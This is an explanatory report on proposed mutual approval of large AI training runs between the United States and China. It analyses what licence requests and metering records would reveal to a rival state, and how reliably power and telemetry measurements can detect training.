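# What a State Reveals When a Rival Must Approve Its AI Training Runs

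## What does a state disclose when a rival must approve its AI training runs?

Mutual approval of AI training runs is a proposed form of arms control in which a state may not begin its largest training runs until a rival state has agreed to them. The proposals usually concern the United States and China. No such arrangement exists as of December 2026. The appeal of mutual approval is that neither side would have to hold back alone or guess whether the other was holding back too. But a state seeking approval has to describe what it plans to do, and a description detailed enough for the rival to judge is also useful to the rival's intelligence service.

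The developing state is the one whose training run needs approval, and the authorizing state is the one that gives or refuses approval. Technical papers usually call them the "prover" and the "verifier".

### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A training run is the sustained computation that produces an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. Chips process a batch of data, measure how far the model's output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. For the most capable models, this takes months on many thousands of specialised chips linked by a fast network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets the threshold for "large-scale" computing at thousands of AI chips over multiple months.

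A training run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation, and the time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, which stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

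Take an illustrative run, invented for the arithmetic and matching no real project:

- 500,000 chips
- a peak of 2×10^15 FLOP per second for each chip
- 40% utilisation
- 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds

At peak, the cluster could perform 10^21 FLOP per second. At 40% of that rate, it performs 4×10^20 FLOP per second, or about 3.1×10^27 FLOP over 90 days. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days, so the total alone does not determine the cluster's size or the run's length.

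A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run needs approval. Domestic law already uses thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The illustrative run is about 300 times larger. Internationally, thresholds have only been proposed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the FLOP used in training and track chips to verify the limits.

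Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives a practical reason for counting the arithmetic used in training, even though the worry is about what the finished model can do. A very large run needs chips, power and coordination, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it, and the evidence appears before the model is complete. Daley also concedes that the measure will become less useful over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, and some models now gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. This matters for disclosure as well as safety, because if the threshold stops tracking what the parties care about, they will want to ask about other things, and the list of facts that a state agreed to reveal at signature may grow.

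### What approval means in practice

Approval could take two broad forms. A treaty could require each state to ask its rival before any run above the threshold and wait for the answer, though a state could break the treaty and start anyway. Alternatively, the restriction could be built into the equipment, so that a chip or a whole cluster works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence that the rival has helped to issue. A state would then have to bypass the restriction before starting an unapproved run.

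Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, sketches the institutions that might surround such a duty. The reference case is an agreement between the United States and China that prohibits any run above a set amount of computation unless the state declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. It would work roughly as follows:

1. National law obliges laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records.
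2. A technical secretariat, which the two governments control jointly, receives narrowly specified reports of chip use.
3. The secretariat compares those reports with inventories of chips and with other monitoring.
4. Where the evidence suggests a breach, the secretariat requests managed access, meaning an inspection within agreed limits.

This falls short of approval. Its purpose is to reduce surprise, and Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". A state that only receives a declaration needs enough information to verify it. A state that can refuse a run also needs grounds for refusing, so it will probably want to know something about the run's purpose or the precautions around it. The disclosures in Daley's case therefore look like a minimum for mutual approval. They may not be, since a treaty could in principle limit the authorizing state to a few yes-or-no questions,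 but approving a run on so little information would take a good deal of trust.

### Three channels and four kinds of fact

Information would reach the authorizing state through three channels. The first is the licence request, which the developing state submits before the run. It includes the planned total and perhaps the start date, the site and the kind of model.

While the chips are running and afterwards, the developing state also discloses metering records, which are logs of chip use such as chip-hours, operations counted or power drawn. The request covers only what the state plans to do, so these records add what actually happened, including unplanned breakdowns and idle weeks.

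The third channel is physical access to sites and equipment. Inspectors may walk through a data centre and count chips. Technicians may install sensors that measure power, or network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data crossing a cable. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet such devices before anyone attaches them to a cluster. A person or device on the premises can still pick up information unrelated to the run, such as the building's layout or security.

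Disclosure extends beyond the runs that need a licence, because a permission system is worth little if a state can train a second model elsewhere without asking. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two jobs, checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second job requires accounting for the activity of every known AI data centre and looking for hidden ones. Facilities that have never hosted a licensed run are therefore subject to scrutiny too, including some that may do classified work.

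The facts themselves are of four kinds:

- Scale: how much computing a run takes and how many chips the state can put on it. In the illustrative run these are 3.1×10^27 FLOP and 500,000 chips.
- Timing: when the run starts, how long it lasts (90 days in the example) and, over several requests, how often new runs come.
- Location: which sites host the chips, and who else uses those sites.
- Workload: what the chips are computing. They may be training a new model or serving an existing one to users, and the particular code, data and design of the model belong here too.

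Daley's list of what a monitor could learn while checking a threshold makes it fairly clear why a rival would want these facts. The monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are (scale and timing), which facilities support national-security work (location), and how a leading laboratory organises "its most valuable industrial process" (workload). A single channel can disclose more than one kind of fact. A log of power use, for example, bears on both scale and timing, and may also indicate something about the workload.

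Designers of verification technology have focused mostly on keeping the workload confidential. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, above all models, data and code, from unauthorised access. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, takes a similar approach in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of checkable claims while withholding model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and "unrelated infrastructure details". One example is the claim that a given set of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones. A state could prove this without revealing its weights or data, but the rival would still learn that the chips exist and what they are for. These schemes give less protection to scale, timing and location, partly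 because showing compliance with a FLOP limit reveals something about scale.

### The rival as reader

A company that files a report with its own government can usually rely on confidentiality rules and on courts to enforce them. A state that files a licence request with a rival has no such recourse. The rival has satellites, signals intelligence, human sources and skilled hackers, and it can keep whatever it receives for as long as it likes. Daley points out that the rival can combine a narrow report with satellite imagery and information on power consumption, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements, turning a seemingly harmless figure into evidence about a development schedule. Daley adds that the rival can return to stored data years later with better AI systems, so the developing state has to consider future methods of inference as well as current ones.

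The same strength is partly reassuring, because the rival may already know much of what the request would contain. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work as one of six ways to verify an agreement. The developing state should be concerned about its marginal exposure, which is what the authorizing state learns from the arrangement that it would not otherwise have known. If satellites have already found the campus that hosts the illustrative run, naming the campus adds little exposure. Disclosing the run's start date, or the share of chips that are out of order, could add more.

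The authorizing state may spy, but the developing state may also cheat. Baker and colleagues require their methods both to work against states determined to hide violations and to keep secrets safe. These aims conflict because closer checks on cheating generally give the checking state more access.

Each government would also both review its rival's training runs and submit its own for approval. Washington would have to provide on its own form any information it requires from Beijing. That gives both sides a reason to keep the form short, but the side with more chips or better methods would still have more to give away. Daley expects that a state would have little incentive to accept monitoring if it believes its lead will prove decisive.

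### Where matters stand in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, but they have agreed on little that anyone could check. The clearest call for the tools that checkable agreements would need came from people inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to do AI research. It says the world lacks such tools today. Fortune (2026), which put the number of signers above 1,200, named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies, and the text does not commit anyone to letting a foreign government approve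 a training run.

In August IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That dialogue was then only starting. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first one. Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular exchange, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

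The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement ran to one page and gave little detail. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the American fact sheet did not define what would count as an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A licence request would disclose plans, which governments guard more closely than the news of past incidents that this channel would carry.

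The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump did say that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, and China's account was that AI would remain "always under human control".

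AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Such a promise doesn't require either state to disclose its training runs, and it would be hard to check. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Washington is thus trying to limit how much computing power China has, while mutual approval would require each side to show the other how it uses its computing power.

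Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon the technology could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, judges that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they stress that many of the technologies still need to be built or rigorously tested. Amodo is already piloting network taps, but on a single rack of Nvidia chips, far fewer than the half million chips in the illustrative run. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a privacy-preserving design for an agreement between rival states, as a draft for specialists to correct.

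*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, may be the most notable recent paper. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong on the Chinese side and Jeffrey Ding on the American. Joint authorship does not bind either government, but it does mean that people in both countries are working on the same question in the same terms. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how a broad goal for AI governance can become a concrete claim that another state could check. It presents three approaches to checking, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, as complementary. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

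## What can the rival infer from licence requests?

There is no real licence request to examine yet, but the likely fields are fairly easy to guess. For the illustrative run, the developing state might enter:

- Total compute: 3.1×10^27 FLOP
- Chips: 500,000, each with a peak of 2×10^15 FLOP per second
- Start date: 1 March 2027
- Duration: 90 days
- Operator: the company or agency that runs the chips
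- Purpose: a general-purpose language model

The rival can often work out an entry that the state leaves blank on a licence request, because simple arithmetic connects several of the entries, even though much of the request looks like logistics.

### Filling in the blanks

The calculation of a run's size appears as a formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

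compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chipmakers publish peak speeds, so a rival that knows the type of chip knows that term. It can then calculate any of the other four terms from the remaining three.

If the form omits the number of chips, the rival can still estimate it by dividing the total compute by each chip's peak speed, the run's duration and the utilisation. The rival has to guess the utilisation, but *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts the typical rate for large runs at 30–50%. For the illustrative run, that gives between 400,000 and 660,000 chips. If the form omits the duration instead, the same method gives 72 to 120 days.

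The rival can calculate utilisation from the declared total, chip count and duration. Half a million chips running at peak speed for 90 days would perform about 7.8×10^27 FLOP, and the declared total is 40% of that, so utilisation is 40%. Utilisation measures engineering skill because it depends on how well the developer keeps the chips supplied with data and how quickly it recovers from breakdowns. A state that reaches 50% gets as much computation from 400,000 chips as a state at 40% gets from 500,000. A government that restricts another state's chip supply would want to know how far better engineering is making up for the shortage.

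How much the rival learns about utilisation depends on how accurate the total has to be. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so the utilisation of the illustrative run could be anywhere from 28% to 52%, which tells the rival little more than it could have assumed. If the total were accurate to two significant figures, the rival would know the utilisation to within about one percentage point. Even then, it would know only the planned rate and would need metering records to learn the rate the developer achieved.

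The arithmetic can also reveal details that the developer wasn't asked to disclose. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Nvidia's H100, for example, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Suppose the form listed 500,000 H100s but no peak speed. At the 16-bit speed, the declared total would imply a utilisation of about 80%, far above the usual range. The rival could conclude that the developer has learned to train at 8 bits.

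Another formula in the Commission's guidelines connects the total to the model itself. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. If the rival learned that the illustrative model had 5 trillion parameters, it could infer about 100 trillion tokens of training data. (In designs that use only part of the model for each token, only the active parameters count.)

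### How much of this is already public?

Outsiders make such estimates today, but with wide margins. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence grade. A "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by 10 and a "speculative" one by about 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which it built from second-hand reports, is graded "speculative". The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It based that estimate mostly on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

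Power capacity offers another way to estimate a training run's compute. The forum page *My picture of the present in AI* converts 300 megawatts into about 200,000 H100s, which gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP over three months at 40% utilisation. The weakest assumption is that one run gets all that power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that a single site in Memphis held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, but three companies use the site. An outsider can count the chips there without knowing how many are used for any one model.

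The rival therefore learns considerably more from a declared total than it could from outside estimates, because even with a 30% tolerance the total is much more precise than the best grade of estimate.

### From compute to capability

A rival would care about the size of a run mainly because size helps predict what the model will be able to do. These predictions use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs. Performance improves fairly predictably with training compute within one family of models, but less predictably across families, because developers use different data and methods. A rival with leading laboratories of its own could also use their unpublished curves.

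Because algorithms also improve, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer doubles its training compute and halves the compute needed for any given level of performance, its effective compute quadruples.

Suppose the developing state's previous large run, a year before the illustrative one, used 6×10^26 FLOP. The illustrative run, at 3.1×10^27 FLOP, is about five times larger. From that increase alone, the rival can infer that the state is keeping pace, since Epoch AI finds that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To forecast capability, the rival must multiply the increase in compute by a year's gain in efficiency, and published estimates of that gain differ enormously.

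Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Several older estimates are lower, including three between roughly 3× and 4× collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end.

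| Efficiency gain in one year | Where the figure comes from | Rise in effective compute after a fivefold rise in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10× |
| 3× | Lowest of the older estimates | 15× |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 50× |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 250× |
| 60× | MIRI | 300× |

The highest figures in the table may be too high for this setting. MIRI measured how fast the cost of matching an existing level of capability falls. A country's largest run usually aims for a level nobody has reached, where efficiency gains may be smaller.

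The rival could turn effective compute into an estimate of capability using a method like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method places models on a single numerical scale, even when they were evaluated on different tests, and can be used for forecasting. The rival would locate the previous model on the scale and project forward. It could be fairly confident that the next model will be stronger, but much less confident about how much stronger.

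### Why the forecast is rough

A licence request contains nothing about algorithms or data, which may matter as much as the number of chips. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency. It also warns that its statistical work assumed that every laboratory had equally good software, which is false. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting this could lower the estimated rate of efficiency growth by as much as a factor of nine.

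Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. A rival that measured efficiency on small models could badly misjudge the efficiency of a 10^27 FLOP run.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, can make it harder for the rival to forecast a model's ability from its training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*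 explains that OpenAI had shifted its effort to reinforcement learning. A rival that saw only the two models' compute totals might have expected GPT-5 to be weaker, even though it was better.

A training request would also leave out the computing a model does when it answers questions, which can add to its abilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat the size of the main training run as a proxy for risk, but they expect that agreements may eventually have to cover reinforcement learning and the use of models too.

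The compute total also depends on what counts towards it. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data, but excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Under a rule like the Commission's, a state could train a very capable model after requesting a licence for only a modest amount of compute.

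All these problems shrink somewhat once the developing state releases the model, because the rival can then test it and compare the results with the declared total. Epoch AI says that efficiency estimates are poor partly because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used. Licence requests would supply that number. After several runs, the rival could estimate how quickly the other side's methods are improving, which may be more useful than any single forecast. To hide that rate of improvement, the developing state would have to keep its models away from outside testers.

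### Advance warning

A start date gives the rival notice of a model before it exists. In the illustrative case, the main computation alone takes 90 days, and further training and testing would probably add weeks or months to that notice. The commentary page *GPT 6* gives an unofficial, approximate timeline in which OpenAI starts training that model around January 2026 and releases it on 3 September, about eight months later.

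The request could come even earlier. The Commission's guidelines note that developers plan a large run and allocate the chips before it begins, so they can estimate its size in advance. A rival that needs time to review the request would presumably want it weeks before the run starts.

The rival wants the agreement to provide, among other things, early warning of violations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want signs of a violation to appear before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. But notice of a legal run is also useful to the rival, which could bring forward a run of its own or tighten its controls on chip exports. Its hackers would also know roughly when there will be finished weights to steal.

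A long planned run may also suggest that the state is short of chips. Epoch AI found that training times for leading models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. If a state asks to run 150,000 chips for ten months, the rival may reasonably suspect that the state could not assemble 300,000 chips for a five-month run.

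### What a series of requests adds

A single request describes one project. Several years of them would come closer to a history of the national programme.

Budgets are the easiest thing to infer. The illustrative run uses 500,000 chips for 90 days, or about 1.1 billion chip-hours, which would cost a little over $2 billion at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The rival can repeat this calculation for each request and track spending from year to year.

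The rival can also work out the minimum number of chips the state has access to. If one request covers 500,000 chips from March to May and another covers 300,000 in April, the state has access to at least 800,000. The rival can tell from the types of chip how far the state still depends on imports.

A change of strategy would appear as a break in the pattern of licence requests. If OpenAI had needed a foreign rival's licence for each model, the rival would have seen the fall in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 before GPT-5 was released. It might not have understood the reason, but it could have directed its intelligence services to find out.

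A crash programme would be even harder to hide from the rival, which could compare each request with the usual fivefold annual growth. A twentyfold jump would stand out, as would a sudden halt in commercial requests while one government project took over the chips. A crash programme is arguably the most important thing a licensing system could reveal, and a state would be strongly tempted to hide it. To do so, the state would have to break the agreement by understating the size of the run or not requesting a licence.

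The threshold determines how detailed the history becomes. Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon give the rival a steady stream of data, whereas one near the size of the largest runs would give it a handful of data points a year.

A developing state could try to obscure its plans by requesting licences for runs it does not intend to carry out. But each extra request gives the rival another reason to refuse, and metering records would later show that the chips had been idle.

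### Operator and purpose

The rival can learn whom to watch from the operator's name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes identity checks for large users of computing power that cover the ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. These are ordinary precautions for a domestic regulator, but a foreign intelligence service could use the list of key personnel to pick people to recruit or hack. A change of operator from a private company to a defence ministry would also be informative, even if every other entry stayed the same.

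The stated purpose of a run is the easiest entry to falsify, but also the hardest to keep short, since the rival may want a detailed answer before deciding whether to allow the run. Even a brief answer can be revealing. "General-purpose language model" tells the rival little, but "model for protein design" reveals a research priority, and perhaps a military one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build. A safety case would probably have to describe the model's design and safeguards, which are among the things a developer most wants to protect.

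### What Europe asks for

The closest existing equivalent to a licence request is the notice that companies must send under the EU's AI Act. Once a company knows that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has at most two weeks to tell the Commission. It reports the estimated total to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. The Commission does not ask for a start date, site or chip count, but a company that used the hardware formula may reveal some of the formula's inputs when it explains its method.

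The notice needs only two items if the company is simply informing the Commission, but it becomes much longer if the company wants a favourable decision. If a developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, the Commission expects actual or forecast test results and strongly advises adding other details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. This longer notice is probably the better guide to mutual approval, where the authorizing state must also reach a judgement.

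Separately, the European Commission can request technical documentation. Its *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. None of this requires a company to wait for permission before training.

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the responsible office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to continue them after August.

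The threshold may change. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed it and that EU governments had urged an update. In May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described it as "currently under review".

### What Washington asked of Chinese buyers

The United States has already tried to use licences for chips, though not for training runs, to collect information about computing in China. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the leading edge, and began to consider them case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the conditions. Sellers had to identify and document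 the downstream users in China, disclose anyone expected to use the chips remotely, and prevent unauthorised remote access. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States.

Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese firms buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China was expected to make in 2026. But according to reports that Tang and Tran cite, Beijing approved imports selectively and warned firms not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In some cases, it reportedly required buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well, under a "70:30" ratio.

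Tang and Tran argue that stricter identity checks raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and can push it towards computing power it controls. That could explain what Beijing did, but so could its long-standing wish to build a domestic chip industry, and the reports do not separate the two motives. The conditions were also one-sided, since Chinese buyers had to identify themselves to Washington while American buyers revealed nothing to Beijing. Under mutual approval, each government would at least receive the same form it had to fill in.

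## What can the rival infer from metering records?

How much the rival can learn from metering records depends mainly on how often the instrument takes a reading and how close it sits to the chip. For the illustrative run, the state could supply records at any of five levels of detail:

| Record | Interval between readings | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | A year | The total amount of computing |
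| Chips in use | A day | When runs start and stop, long outages, idle weeks |
| Power drawn by the whole facility | Seconds or fractions of a second | Short outages and, with a fast meter, the rhythm of training |
| Telemetry from each chip | About a second | Whether that chip is training a model, and how much memory it is using |
| A probe on one circuit board | Less than a millisecond | The phases within a single step of training |

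A facility meter may take readings more often than the chips' own counters, but it measures all the chips together, so it usually gives less detail about any one job.

### Yearly totals and daily logs

Half a million chips could supply about 4.4 billion chip-hours in a year. The illustrative run uses about 1.1 billion of them. If the state reports that its chips were busy for 3.5 billion chip-hours, the rival can subtract the 1.1 billion for the licensed run and conclude that 2.4 billion went to other work. The rival cannot tell how much of that was experiments, smaller training runs or serving models to users, and it learns almost nothing about timing.

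The rival could use a daily power log to date the start and end of a training run to within a day. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the typical power demand of a large training job as a steep climb, a long stretch of high demand, and a sharp drop at the end if no other work is waiting.

The rival could also work out how efficiently the run used its chips. Suppose the illustrative run took 104 days instead of the planned 90. If it still performed 3.1×10^27 FLOP, the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed, not the planned 40%. The rival might even be able to tell from the log why the developer missed its target, since two weeks of downtime would look different from chips that stayed busy but ran slowly throughout.

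Every operation uses some electricity, so total energy gives a rough check on total FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, reports that the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied about twofold, even within one number format. In the worst case, the authors calculate, an energy reading cannot rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and some formats run faster.) Further checks and assumptions reduce it to 0.059, but at least one of those checks relies on methods that no verifier can use today.

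An inspector has to allow for that worst case because the state may be trying to cheat. An intelligence analyst needs only a best guess. If the state is running its chips normally, the analyst can get a fair estimate of the computing done by assuming a typical amount of energy per unit of computing. A record that is weak evidence of compliance can therefore still be useful intelligence.

### Why training has a rhythm

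Each repetition of the training cycle is called an iteration. The chips run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), then work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass). They exchange their results so they all apply the same correction. Finally, a routine called the optimizer updates the weights.

AI chips use much more power when computing than when communicating. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), explain that the chips' power use rises and falls together because they all have to synchronise in every iteration. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing these swings, reports that an Nvidia H100's power use drops by about 80% while it communicates, and gives the example of a load that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. A single large training job can make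 the power use of a whole 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 chips swing, according to Ardestani, Piga and colleagues in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026).

The cycle often takes about a second, though it can take much longer. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

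During the optimizer update, a chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does relatively little arithmetic, so its power use dips briefly in a recognisable way.

Serving a finished model, called inference, involves no backward pass and no update. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much as inference for each token. User requests also start and finish at different moments, so the load on a busy service rarely follows a regular cycle.

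### How reliably can instruments recognise training?

The most detailed evidence comes from Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 genuine traces, each five seconds long. Of these, 680 came from inference and three kinds of training on 17 language models, and the other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and matrix multiplication.

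A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, then sorted the traces into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update did the most to distinguish training from the other categories. The classifier was still right about 95% of the time when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, which still left about 38,000 readings a second.

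It is unclear how far the 97% would carry over to a data centre. The experiment used one chip, so it involved none of the communication between chips that makes large-scale training so visible. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, while the illustrative model has 5 trillion. The inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the token-by-token writing of answers, which takes up much of a real service's time. Such a probe also requires physical access to the equipment, and probably a lasting presence on the site.

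A chip's built-in counters can reveal training without a probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such counters on Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked on types of chip that were not in its training data, which partly eases the concern that the H200 study used only one chip.

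About 3% of the classifier's verdicts on other work were false alarms. At that rate, if half a million chips were all serving users, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 of them at any moment, so a verifier would have to combine readings over time and across chips. A bigger problem is that the developing state controls the chips and the software that reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say that their result holds only if nobody can forge the readings, and the tamper-resistant equipment needed to guarantee this does not exist yet.

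A meter on the facility's power supply avoids that problem because the authorizing state can own it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could pick out the rhythm of training from the combined load of a whole site. The rhythm drifts as parts overheat or network links clog, so their detector tracks it. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with severe drift.

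To achieve this, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second can miss a one-second rhythm entirely, because every reading covers one peak and one dip. Detection fell to about a third with such a meter. Ordinary equipment may not be good enough. The rack sensors that Ardestani and colleagues describe average over one second and log a value every few seconds. Such logs would show outages and the start of a run, but probably not the rhythm unless the iterations were slow.

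The 96% comes from synthetic data. Kimpson and colleagues generated the training traces with the data-centre power model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), and they had to build the inference model themselves. Their simulated runs completed roughly one iteration a second, so the method is untested on the slower runs seen in practice. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Combining the windows cut this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

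Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector, and even a correct alarm does not reveal how large the run is. Some operators smooth out their power swings to protect the grid, which can unintentionally hide the rhythm. The authorizing state might then ask to put its meter closer to the chips, where it would also pick up more information.

So far, disguising training appears to make it much less efficient. The strategies that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28–69%, and the strongest that Kimpson and colleagues found required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

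### What a spy gets from the same data

Rahman and Tajdari call their signals "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because the counters give no access to weights, training data or design settings. That description is fair for the workload's content, but it does not cover scale and timing, which are often what a foreign government most wants to know.

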